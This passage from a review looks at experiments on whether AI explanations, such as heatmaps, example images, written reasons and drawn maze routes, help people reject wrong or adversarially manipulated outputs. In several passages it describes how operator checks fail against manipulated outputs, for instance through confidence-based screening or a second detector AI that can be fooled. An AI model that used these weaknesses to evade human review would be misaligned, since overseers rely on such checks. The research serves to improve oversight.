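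The dog pictures suggest why people were persuaded. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation mostly highlighted a part of the dog's body, often the face, where a person would look to judge the breed. When the network labelled an adversarial image of a collie "Shetland sheepdog", the nearest examples were sheepdogs that looked very much like the collie. With everyday images, the examples could expose the mistake. The altered photograph labelled "lorikeet" showed a bee-eater, which lacked the blue and orange pattern seen in the examples.

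Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets partly to knowledge, since few lay people can tell dog breeds apart. Participants said they knew the class on the label in about 80% of everyday trials but only 42% of dog trials when they saw confidence only. Within the dog trials, however, people who saw confidence only were about as accurate on breeds they said they knew (61.9%) as on the others (61.6%). Either the participants overestimated their knowledge, or recognising a breed's name was not enough to check a label.

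The 11 experts were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, and judged only everyday images. The five who used Grad-CAM rejected 32 of 46 adversarial images (70%), and the six who used nearest examples rejected 47 of 64 (73%). These rates are close to those of lay participants. No expert group was shown confidence alone, so the experiment cannot show whether either explanation helped them.

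### Acceptance and discrimination

If explanations make people accept everything more readily, they should also make people accept correct outputs more often. The results for the unaltered dog photographs, half of which had correct labels, provide a test of this.

| Unaltered dog photographs | All labels accepted | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
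| Confidence only | 66.7% | 75.1% | 58.3% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 69.1% | 77.9% | 60.5% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.3% | 79.0% | 67.5% | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Conspicuous object | 62.7% | 71.2% | 53.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Nearest examples | 73.4% | 79.6% | 67.0% | 0.39 | 0.63 |

(The acceptance rates come from Nguyen and colleagues. The values of *d′* and *c* are calculated from them and are rough, because they pool all participants.)

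Grad-CAM fits the claim well, although its effect is small. People accepted slightly more of both the right and the wrong labels, and *d′* hardly changed. With Extremal Perturbation and nearest examples, acceptance rose by almost seven points and *d′* fell by about 0.1. With so few decisions, the fall in *d′* could be due to chance, but the rise in acceptance is harder to attribute to chance. Combining the adversarial images with the correctly labelled photographs gives similar results, with *d′* at 1.16 for confidence only, 1.15 for Grad-CAM, 1.02 for Extremal Perturbation and 1.03 for nearest examples.

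The control heatmap had the opposite effect. People who saw it rejected more labels, both right and wrong, and their *d′* was almost the same as with confidence only. The heatmap often covered the dog's whole body and sometimes an irrelevant area, and Nguyen and colleagues think this poor quality made people suspicious. How convincing a heatmap looked could therefore change how willing people were to accept a label, with little effect on how well they told right labels from wrong ones.

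High-confidence mistakes matter here because manipulated outputs can also come with high confidence. When the network mislabelled an unaltered dog photograph with a confidence of at least 0.8, people who saw only the confidence score rejected just 26% of the labels. The rate was lower with each of the three explanations, at 20% with Grad-CAM, 19% with nearest examples and 15% with Extremal Perturbation. Each figure is based on only about a hundred decisions.

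The results for everyday images fit the claim less well. No explanation raised acceptance of unaltered images by more than two points. By the same calculation, *d′* was 1.34 with confidence only, 1.47 with Grad-CAM and 1.58 with nearest examples. People with nearest examples accepted more of the right labels than people with confidence only (89% against 86%) and rejected more of the wrong ones (63% against 61%), so the examples did more than make them agree more often. Across all everyday images, they were significantly more accurate than people with Grad-CAM or the control heatmap, but the researchers do not report a significant advantage over confidence only.

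Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be if the unaltered images occurred in their natural proportions, with far more correct labels. For dogs, nearest examples then gave the highest accuracy, 82.9%, and were the only display to beat an automatic confidence cut-off, which scored 81.1%. But they also had the lowest rejection rate for adversarial dog images. An organisation that chose a display by its accuracy on ordinary traffic could therefore choose the one that lets through the most manipulated outputs.

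The classifier and the explanation methods are old, and later experiments use reasons written by language models. Those experiments test ordinary mistakes, not manipulated outputs, so they can show whether written reasons make people more willing to accept wrong outputs in general, but not how people respond to an attack.

### Written reasons

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. Participants saw a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1, based on each car's photographs and technical details, which was right for 12 cars and wrong for four. Half the participants also saw the model's reasons. Separately, the researchers varied whether participants saw the model's verdicts from the photographs alone and from the technical details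 alone. These partial verdicts are also explanations in the broad sense, because they show how the model reached its overall verdict.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied fact-checking. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a small language model, which was wrong about half of them. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on.

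| Without → with the explanation | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices: written reasons | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 0.27 → 0.35 |
| Car prices: partial verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 58.1% → 64.2% | 0.31 → 0.30 |
| Fact-checking: reasons for the verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| Fact-checking: reasons for uncertainty | 72.8% → 71.4% | 35.5% → 32.1% | 0.98 → 1.03 |

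(In the fact-checking rows, choosing to do more research counts as a rejection, although it is a milder response. The values of *d′* are again calculated from the pooled rates.)

The partial verdicts produced the clearest case of overreliance. People accepted more right advice and more wrong advice, both changes were statistically significant, and *d′* stayed the same. The whole effect came from cars for which the partial verdicts agreed. For those cars, people overrode 37.5% of the wrong advice without the partial verdicts and 25.0% with them. Yet Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not its partial verdicts agreed. People treated agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share errors.

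Written reasons for the car prices had a milder effect. They significantly increased acceptance of right advice, but the rate at which participants overrode wrong advice fell only from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not significant (p = 0.515). Allowing for chance, the rate with reasons could have been anywhere from roughly 32% to 44%, so the result neither demonstrates more overreliance nor rules out a considerable increase. Participants had been overriding too much right advice, so accepting more advice of any kind helped them. The odds of a correct decision rose by 16%, which could be mistaken for better oversight. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that the reasons helped people tell right advice from wrong.

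The fact-checking experiment found no significant effect of explanations on how often people used the model's verdicts. When people saw reasons for the verdict, the results weakly fit a general tendency to accept more of the model's verdicts, right or wrong. Each group made only about 280 decisions on wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a real increase of ten points. Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations need not cause overreliance when people can easily reach the evidence.

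In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations win more agreement. They had GPT-4o predict whether students would pass a course and whether people earned more than a certain income. The 320 participants saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

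Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive explanations was not significant, and extremely persuasive ones seemed less effective. This suggests that the presence of a reason mattered more than its forcefulness, though the exaggerated language of the strongest versions may also have deterred people. In an exploratory analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some groups more. This is evidence of overreliance, though weaker than a planned test would have provided.

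### Screening innovations

Overreliance can also mean rejecting something valuable because an AI recommends rejecting it. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage projects. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners. The projects were real entries in a global health competition run by MIT Solve, an organisation that supports social ventures. Evaluators worked without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with the same recommendations and written reasons.

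Lane and colleagues found that giving evaluators reasons made them follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions. They also warned that written reasons may lead people to reject unconventional projects with high potential. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a later version of the research, which compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Recommendations improved decision quality only when they came without reasons. The reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject a project, so they turned down more projects that the panel would have advanced.

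These evaluators were doing a real selection task, which makes the experiment closer to an operator's work than judging beer reviews. But the standard of correctness was less certain, because nobody yet knows which young projects will succeed. A wrong recommendation here means one that the panel disagreed with. An earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), emphasised that evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's advice overrode it more often, especially when it came with reasons. The later version, which Wright quotes, emphasises that reasons suppressed useful overrides by replacing people's own checks. Both could be true if reasons help the few people who examine them closely and discourage the rest from checking.

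### Less checking

There is more direct evidence that people check less when they are given an explanation. In the fact-checking experiment, 83% of participants without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those given reasons for the verdict and 55% of those given reasons for uncertainty. Everyone had the same access to the documents, so participants probably read the explanations instead of some of the evidence.

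*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a similar result from an eye-tracking study, in which explanations drew participants' attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. Participants welcomed the explanations, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but participants did not accept significantly more of it.

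Reading less of the evidence does not always lead to worse decisions. Fact-checkers with explanations told right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as those without them. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so people may have learned enough from them, or from opening a single document. Some participants said the explanations had helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. The danger is greater when the explanation leaves out the detail that would expose a mistake, because people who would have found it in the evidence may no longer look.

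The strongest counterexample comes from the LSAT, one of the tasks on which Bansal and colleagues had found more overreliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw an AI's answers alone or with reasons written by a language model. The reasons increased agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found the right answer also rose, from 27.5% to 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. These figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people who saw reasons did better than if they had accepted every answer.

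If people had merely accepted more of the AI's answers, they would have found fewer right answers when it was wrong, but they found more. They still failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes. Explanations written by experts also improved both figures, though by less (to 68.3% and 36.2%). One likely reason for the difference from the dog-breed results is that an LSAT question contains all the information needed to test an argument about it, while a lay person looking at a heatmap of a collie's face has no comparable way to find out that the label is wrong.

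## The case that explanations help only when they make checking easier

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In their view, it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes how the model reached that answer. Their theory could explain why written reasons helped with LSAT questions and heatmaps did not help with dog breeds.

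Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI answers whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and a person accepts or rejects the answer. Without an explanation, the person must solve the maze, trust the AI blindly or ignore it. If the AI draws its route, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick.

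A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that crosses a wall does not prove that there is none, because another route may exist. Similarly, a security analyst can check a reported threat by reading the suspicious log line that an AI highlights, but the AI has no such line to highlight when its output is "no threat found".

A heatmap over a collie's face does not make the label "Shetland sheepdog" any easier to check, because it does not supply the knowledge needed to tell the two breeds apart. Fok and Weld add that people tend to take highlighted features as confirmation when the features match their expectations, and often explain away any mismatch.

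To support the theory, they sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. It did in five: a maze task, two kinds of trivia question and two sets of multiple-choice questions. In all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The heatmaps that Nguyen and colleagues tested are among the 24.

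The theory fits the results almost perfectly, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were public, so their list illustrates the theory more than it tests it. They put Bansal and colleagues' LSAT arguments among the explanations that don't allow verification, but in the later LSAT experiment, written reasons did help people recover from the AI's mistakes. They describe verifiability as a spectrum that depends on the person, the task and the explanation, which is realistic but makes the theory harder to refute.

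### The price of a check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. People can rely on the AI, check its answer or do the task themselves. They weigh the effort each option takes against its chance of being right, though not necessarily consciously, and pick the one that seems best. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking take much less effort than doing the task alone. If reading the AI's reasoning takes as long as answering the question, people have no more reason to check than before.

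Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put a simpler version of this choice into a formula. A right decision earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task oneself takes effort worth λ. A rational person then accepts the AI's answer when

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

Here *P_AI* is the probability that the AI is right, and *P_H* is the probability that the person would be right if they solved the task themselves. Because solving the task always takes effort, a person can rationally accept the AI's answer even when their own would be more reliable.

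The formula covers only accepting and solving, but it extends to checking if *P_H* stands for the chance of a right decision after a check and λ for the points lost by checking. Suppose a right decision earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and checking loses 2 points but leads to the right decision 95% of the time. Checking then has a higher expected score than accepting only if the output is less than 85% likely to be right. If an explanation reduces the loss from checking to half a point, the cut-off rises to 92.5%, so the person checks more outputs.

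### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their model on 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. In most of the studies, the AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot tests. When the suggestion was wrong, the AI's route always went through a wall.

| Comparison | Maze | Participants | Reduction in overreliance (95% interval) |
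|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn route or suggestion only | Easy (10 × 10) | 170 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| | Medium (25 × 25) | the same 170 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| | Hard (50 × 50) | 170 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Drawn route or written directions | Medium | 170 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| | Hard | 170 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct maze | Hard | 114 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

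(The reductions are model coefficients, apparently on a scale of log-odds. On that scale, 1.74 would take someone from accepting half of the wrong suggestions to accepting about 15%.)

The drawn route made no clear difference on easy mazes, which people could solve quickly themselves, but it clearly reduced overreliance on hard ones. People's accuracy on the hard mazes also rose. Accuracy would not have risen if the route had only made people more suspicious, because most suggestions were right.

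The written directions described the same route as the drawing, but as a list of moves ("left, up, right") that people had to trace through the maze word by word. Overreliance was no lower with these directions than with no explanation. Since both forms gave the same information, the benefit of the drawn route must have come from how easy it was to check.

In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But the software could change the colour only because it already had the location of the error, so the blue line was closer to an error warning than an explanation.

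The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Its 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits for a maze without an explanation and fewer credits for one with an explanation. They would give up about 17 more credits for a drawn route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. So they valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work, as the model predicts.

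All of this evidence comes from a puzzle that Vasconcelos and colleagues chose because it suited the theory. They had first tried a reading task, in which the AI highlighted its answer in a passage of one or five paragraphs, but stopped early because the explanations seemed to have no large effect. They think people could skim five paragraphs easily, so the explanations saved little effort. Many participants did report skimming, but the researchers proposed this reason only after the task had failed. They also caution that highlights in image classification only partly show what a model did, unlike a route that displays every step.

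### When people don't know the answer

Some decisions are hard because several answers seem plausible, and more effort may not settle them, whereas anyone who persists with a hard maze will find the exit and know that it is right. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied decisions of the first kind in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose the profession of the person described from a list of five. Participants saw an AI's answer above the text, and about half also saw LIME highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

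The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. The researchers measured difficulty by how much participants disagreed when they judged a biography without the AI. In one of the easiest, the AI labelled an elementary-school teacher "professor". In one of the hardest, it labelled a teacher "psychologist" because her biography described how she helped children overcome learning difficulties.

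| Share who chose the AI's wrong answer | Without AI | AI's answer only | AI's answer with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy biographies | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard | 51% | 74% | 77% |

(The percentages are calculated from the published regression coefficients.)

Highlights reduced overreliance on the AI when biographies were easy, but the benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder. This interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.039), but the difference between the two AI groups was not significant at any one level of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues did not analyse the biographies that the AI had got right, so the highlights may have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, or may only have led them to reject more answers on easy biographies.

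In one experiment, explanations helped when mazes were hard, and in the other, they helped when biographies were easy. Both results make sense if an explanation can save effort but cannot replace knowledge. A drawn route saves people a long search, and anyone can check it. With highlighted words, readers must still judge whether the words point to a teacher or a psychologist, which they can do only if they already have a good idea of the answer.

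In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues had 26 people think aloud while they did the biography task or guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's prediction. Half the cases also came with LIME weights, and the other half with two similar training examples. Each example showed the AI's prediction and the correct answer, so participants could see whether the AI had been wrong about similar people.

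Participants overrode the AI for three reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer. One, for example, knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored the prediction. Others disagreed with the weight the AI had given to a feature, and others noticed a sign that the AI was unreliable in that case. Participants who felt unsure tended to study the explanation more closely and accept the prediction if they found nothing wrong.

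| Correct final answers when the AI was wrong | With feature weights | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Person had been right alone | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Person had been wrong alone | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

(These figures combine the two tasks.)

When shown feature weights, people who had been wrong on their own almost never corrected the AI, and people who had been right gave up their answer more often than they kept it. Examples worked better, mainly because participants could use them to check the AI with little knowledge. When the AI was wrong and had also misjudged both of the similar cases shown as examples, participants answered correctly 20 out of 23 times. But the numbers are small, and no group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so either the weights or the prediction alone may have led people to give up correct answers.

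### Paying people to think

If people weigh effort against reward, they should rely less on the AI when working independently brings a greater reward. The bonus in the maze studies had this effect. Holstein and colleagues tested the idea further with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's label and its confidence, but no explanation, and chose whether to accept the label or classify the photograph themselves.

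One group of 60 earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the task. A third group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen to solve the task on a photograph for which the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels accepted without solving | 51% | 13% | 20% |
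| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |

The bonuses sharply reduced reliance on the AI, but overall accuracy hardly changed. This was partly because some people chose to solve the task themselves and then entered the AI's label to collect the bonus, as several admitted. Others may have reached the same label independently, so it is hard to know how much extra thinking the bonuses prompted. The bonuses also made people accept fewer of the AI's labels on photographs where it was usually more accurate than they were.

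The targeted bonus improved accuracy where human judgement was most useful. However, whether a label carried the bonus depended on the AI's confidence. Participants offered this bonus accepted 45% of the labels that didn't carry it, compared with 10% of those that did. A manipulated output with high confidence would carry no bonus, so the scheme would direct people's effort away from it.

### Citations to the steps of an analysis

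Drawn routes have a rough equivalent in office work. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that analyses records of website visits and links each figure in its answer to the steps that produced it. If the chatbot claims that 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70 came through email, a user can open the citation to see which visits it selected, and may notice that it never filtered them by age.

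The researchers ran two experiments with 90 people each. Participants rated the accuracy of ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The claims came with no explanation, with the program code behind them, or with citations. In the first experiment, every claim was correct, and both code and citations raised the ratings. In the second, four of the ten were wrong.

| Average rating in the second experiment | No explanation | Code | Citations |
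|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Incorrect claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Without an explanation, people rated the incorrect claims slightly higher than the correct ones. With citations, they believed the correct claims more and the incorrect ones much less, which is what a useful explanation should achieve. But the interface also showed each incorrect claim and the step that contradicted it in red, so participants could have rejected those claims because of the colour, without checking anything.

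The results for code may therefore be better evidence for the theory. The code carried no red marks, and more than half of the people who saw it were beginners at programming or had never programmed. The code still lowered belief in incorrect claims and raised belief in correct ones. Law and colleagues note that they measured beliefs, not decisions. The red marks also depend on a second AI to detect errors. If a manipulated claim deceived that AI as well, the interface would mark the claim as correct.

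### Errors that people could spot unaided

If explanations help by making checks easier, they can help little when a check is already very easy, as with the accordion labelled "breastplate". A heatmap also cannot help someone who lacks the knowledge to check the label at all. This would explain why heatmaps did not clearly help with either everyday objects or dogs in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

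But people don't always reject the errors they could spot. Only 4% of Zhang and colleagues' participants chose the wrong profession for the easy biographies on their own, but 21% did once the AI had suggested it. Highlights reduced this to 13%, undoing about half of the increase. This is the best argument for showing explanations with manipulated outputs that are easy to spot, because an operator who doesn't need the information may still need a reason to look again. The evidence is thin, because the difference was not significant on its own and the mistakes were ordinary errors, not manipulations.

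Highlights can also discourage people from looking properly. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study complained that the highlights made them "think less", and another described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the text.

High confidence makes the problem worse. In the example with points, a check led to the right decision 95% of the time. An operator who believes a displayed confidence of 99% would have no reason to check the output, even if checking took no effort. Making checks easier therefore offers little protection against manipulated outputs if operators use the AI's confidence to decide which outputs to check.

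Explanations can help most when the fault in a manipulated output is slow to find unaided but quick to check once pointed out, such as a false figure in a long analysis. But this works only if the explanation reveals the fault. Vasconcelos and colleagues ensured this by drawing every wrong route through a wall, whereas operators have no guarantee that an explanation will reveal the fault in a manipulated output.

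## Whether an explanation carries any sign that the output is wrong

Few explanations carry a sign as clear as a route that crosses a wall. How far an explanation *e* should change an operator's mind depends on how much more often explanations like it accompany right outputs than wrong ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid e)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid e)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(e\mid\text{right})}{P(e\mid\text{wrong})}$$

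Suppose a classifier labels nine out of ten pictures correctly, and its heatmap covers a sensible part of the picture for 90% of those correct labels.

| Wrong labels with a sensible heatmap | Chance the label is right after a sensible heatmap | Chance the label is right after an odd heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 82% |
| 30% | 96% | 56% |

In the first row, the heatmap is such weak evidence that an operator who sees an odd one should still expect the label to be right. Explanations can expose mistakes only if the real figures are closer to the second row. If they are closer to the first, people who treat a sensible heatmap as strong support will accept more outputs, both correct and wrong.

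### Questions about the model and questions about the image

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared showing people heatmaps with showing them no explanation. Of these 47, 55% reported a benefit, 30% a negative effect and 70% no effect. These percentages overlap because some studies found different results in different conditions. Müller attributes much of the disagreement to the tasks the studies used. Some tasks were about the model, and people judged which label the AI would give, whether it would err or whether it had a hidden flaw, while others were about the image itself, such as naming a bird or deciding whether a tumour was present.

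When people had to judge the model, heatmaps tended to help if the model was wrong, and made no difference or did harm if it was right. When people had to judge the image, heatmaps helped only if the model was right. Müller considers this plausible because someone judging the model needs to notice that it used the wrong part of the image, while someone judging the image needs to find the part that matters.

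This partly reconciles the two adversarial-image experiments. Folke and colleagues set a task about the model, asking people to predict a label they could not see, so the heatmap was a useful clue. Nguyen and colleagues showed people the label and asked only whether it fitted the photograph. Müller counts this as a task about the image, and the heatmap could add less to it.

The photographs also differed, and many of the dogs were hard to identify. But this difficulty cannot be the only reason, because Grad-CAM did not help Nguyen's participants reject adversarial images of everyday objects either.

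Müller's pattern may also have a less encouraging explanation, that heatmaps make people more suspicious in tasks about the model and more accepting in tasks about the image, without making them any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Folke's results suggest a modest improvement in that ability on top of such a shift, but Nguyen's results for Grad-CAM and dogs show no improvement.

There is also little evidence that heatmaps help with tasks about the image when the AI's output is right. Müller cites five studies. In one, a study of medical images by Sayres and colleagues (2019), heatmaps made doctors more accurate only when the disease was present, and led them to diagnose it when it was absent. The other four are about learning, and found that heatmaps taught novices which features separate similar classes. Müller's table lists two of those four as tasks about the model rather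 than the image.

An operator's task falls on the line between tasks about the image and tasks about the model. Müller concedes that this line is thin and compares two tasks with the same structure. The review counts deciding whether a word matches part of a picture as a task about the image, but deciding whether to accept an AI's label for a picture as a task about the model. When people doing the second kind of task could see the label, heatmaps did not reliably help them reject wrong labels. Maehigashi and colleagues (2023), for example, found that well-placed heatmaps led people to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Whether people can already see the output may therefore matter more than whether the question is about the model or the picture.

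### Why heatmaps for right and wrong labels look alike

Grad-CAM highlights the image regions that support the displayed label, so a wrong label usually gets a heatmap too. If the evidence for the wrong label is in the same place as the evidence for the right one, the two heatmaps look the same. This is likely when two classes share their parts, as dog breeds do, because much of the evidence for any breed is on the face. Müller suggests that heatmaps failed to help with Colin and colleagues' fox pictures, and with several other sets of mistakes, because they looked almost identical for right and wrong predictions.

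The highlighted area moves when the cause of the mistake is in a specific part of the picture, such as snow behind a husky or a caption under a photograph. Müller finds the most consistent benefits in studies where people looked for such flaws, and concludes in the review that heatmaps can help people understand that an AI may err, but only if the causes are tied to a location. Some classes are not tied to a location. In a 2024 study by Müller and colleagues, people could use highlighted segments to recognise a class defined by a single object, but found this harder when the class depended on relations between objects or on the whole scene.

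A heatmap may not help even when it highlights the wrong object. Shen and Huang's participants did no better with heatmaps than without them when the classifier had labelled a different object in the photograph, although the heatmap would presumably cover that object and reveal the mistake.

Altering a photograph can change which breed the network detects in a dog's face without moving the highlighted area off the face. The heatmaps for Nguyen's dog images mostly stayed on the dog's body. Other alterations might move the highlighted area somewhere strange, so a result for one kind of manipulation may not hold for another.

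People also may not use the location at all. Müller was surprised to find that even badly distorted heatmaps rarely lowered performance. When Chu and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate ages from photographs of faces, for instance, participants were about as accurate with distorted heatmaps as with normal ones, probably because people already know where to look on a face and need help estimating an age from the wrinkles. Worse, when participants in Cau and colleagues (2023) saw heatmaps, they agreed more often with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones.

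### When the highlighted words look suspicious

Experiments with text can test this more cleanly, because researchers can change the explanation and keep the output the same. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) reports an experiment in which 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations. For one group, LIME highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". For another, it highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife". A third group saw no highlights.

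The highlights were faithful to two real models, which the researchers had trained on different vocabularies. Both models gave the same answer for all 14 biographies. Gendered highlights therefore showed that a model had reached its answer in a dubious way, but the answer was no more likely to be wrong than with the other highlights.

| | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
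| Wrong recommendations overridden | 50% | 46% | 51% |
| Right recommendations overridden | 31% | 32% | 36% |
| *d′* | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

(The rates follow from the published results for 12 of the biographies, half of which had wrong recommendations. The values of *d′* are rough, because they pool all participants.)

People overrode significantly more recommendations when gendered words were highlighted than when job-related ones were (43.5% against 39.0%). But neither kind of highlight improved their accuracy or helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. With gendered highlights, they overrode the recommendation "teacher" more often for women who were professors (63%, against 59% without highlights), but also for women who were teachers (44% against 40%). Neither of these last two increases was clearly significant.

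Schoeffer and colleagues mainly studied fairness, which the gendered highlights improved. The gap between male and female professors in how often participants mistook them for teachers fell from 19.3 to 9.7 points. So an explanation can give people a good reason to object to a model without indicating which of its outputs are wrong. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, had also found that people could partly tell when an AI was right, and that explanations did not significantly change this.

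For *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) collected 156 explanations from 40 people, who justified answers to questions about a text by highlighting parts of it or writing a reason. They then showed 136 other participants AI answers, half of them wrong. The answers came with explanations from people, from two attribution methods or from ChatGPT, or with no explanation.

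Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine-made ones, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Scores were highest with explanations from the integrated gradients method, which people rated lowest. Participants who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations also performed better. Pafla and colleagues use the term "dilemma of AI errors" to describe how an explanation that supports an answer better can do more damage when the answer is wrong.

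The experiment does not establish that this worry is correct, though it is a reasonable one. Half the answers were wrong, so anyone who distrusted the AI had an advantage regardless of what the explanations said. Participants also rated explanations of right answers as more helpful and of higher quality than explanations of wrong ones. The explanations of wrong answers may therefore have contained some visible sign that the answer was wrong, but participants may equally have spotted the wrong answer first and then rated its explanation lower.

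### Explanations that are themselves wrong

An explanation can be wrong because it does not fit the output it accompanies, states something false, mentions features that are not in the picture, or misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Operators have some chance of noticing the first three errors, but they cannot see the fourth on the screen.

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied explanations that did not fit the label. Their 136 participants, many of them birdwatchers, each identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's label and an explanation. The AI labeled six birds correctly and six incorrectly, and half the explanations in each set were incorrect. Some participants saw the three training pictures most similar to the photograph. The researchers called such an explanation correct if all three pictures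 showed the species on the label, even if the label was wrong, and incorrect if at least two did not.

| With example pictures | Pictures match the label | Pictures don't match |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong: kept their own right answer** | | |
| Experts | 29% | 57% |
| Non-experts | 4% | 6% |
| **AI right: gave up their own wrong answer** | | |
| Experts | 56% | 40% |
| Non-experts | 91% | 65% |

When the pictures matched the wrong label, experts usually abandoned a correct initial answer. They were about twice as likely to keep it when the pictures didn't match. Each figure for experts is based on at most 126 decisions, and probably far fewer, because it counts only cases where the person's initial answer was right, or only cases where it was wrong.

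Mismatched pictures also made experts less willing to follow right labels, though the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.10), so part of the effect was general suspicion. But some of the pictures also contained real evidence that the label was wrong. When mismatched pictures appeared with a wrong label, they showed the species in the photograph about 60% of the time. For example, the AI labelled a Tennessee warbler "orange-crowned warbler", and all three pictures were of Tennessee warblers. The display did not name the birds in the pictures, so only someone who could recognise them would have noticed. This probably explains why non-experts gained almost nothing.

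Nguyen's example pictures all came from the class the classifier had chosen, so they could never show the right class when the label was wrong. Morrison's search wasn't limited to that class, so it could show the right one. It might still fail for adversarial images, because it compares pictures by the classifier's own internal features, and an alteration that changes the label may also change which pictures count as similar.

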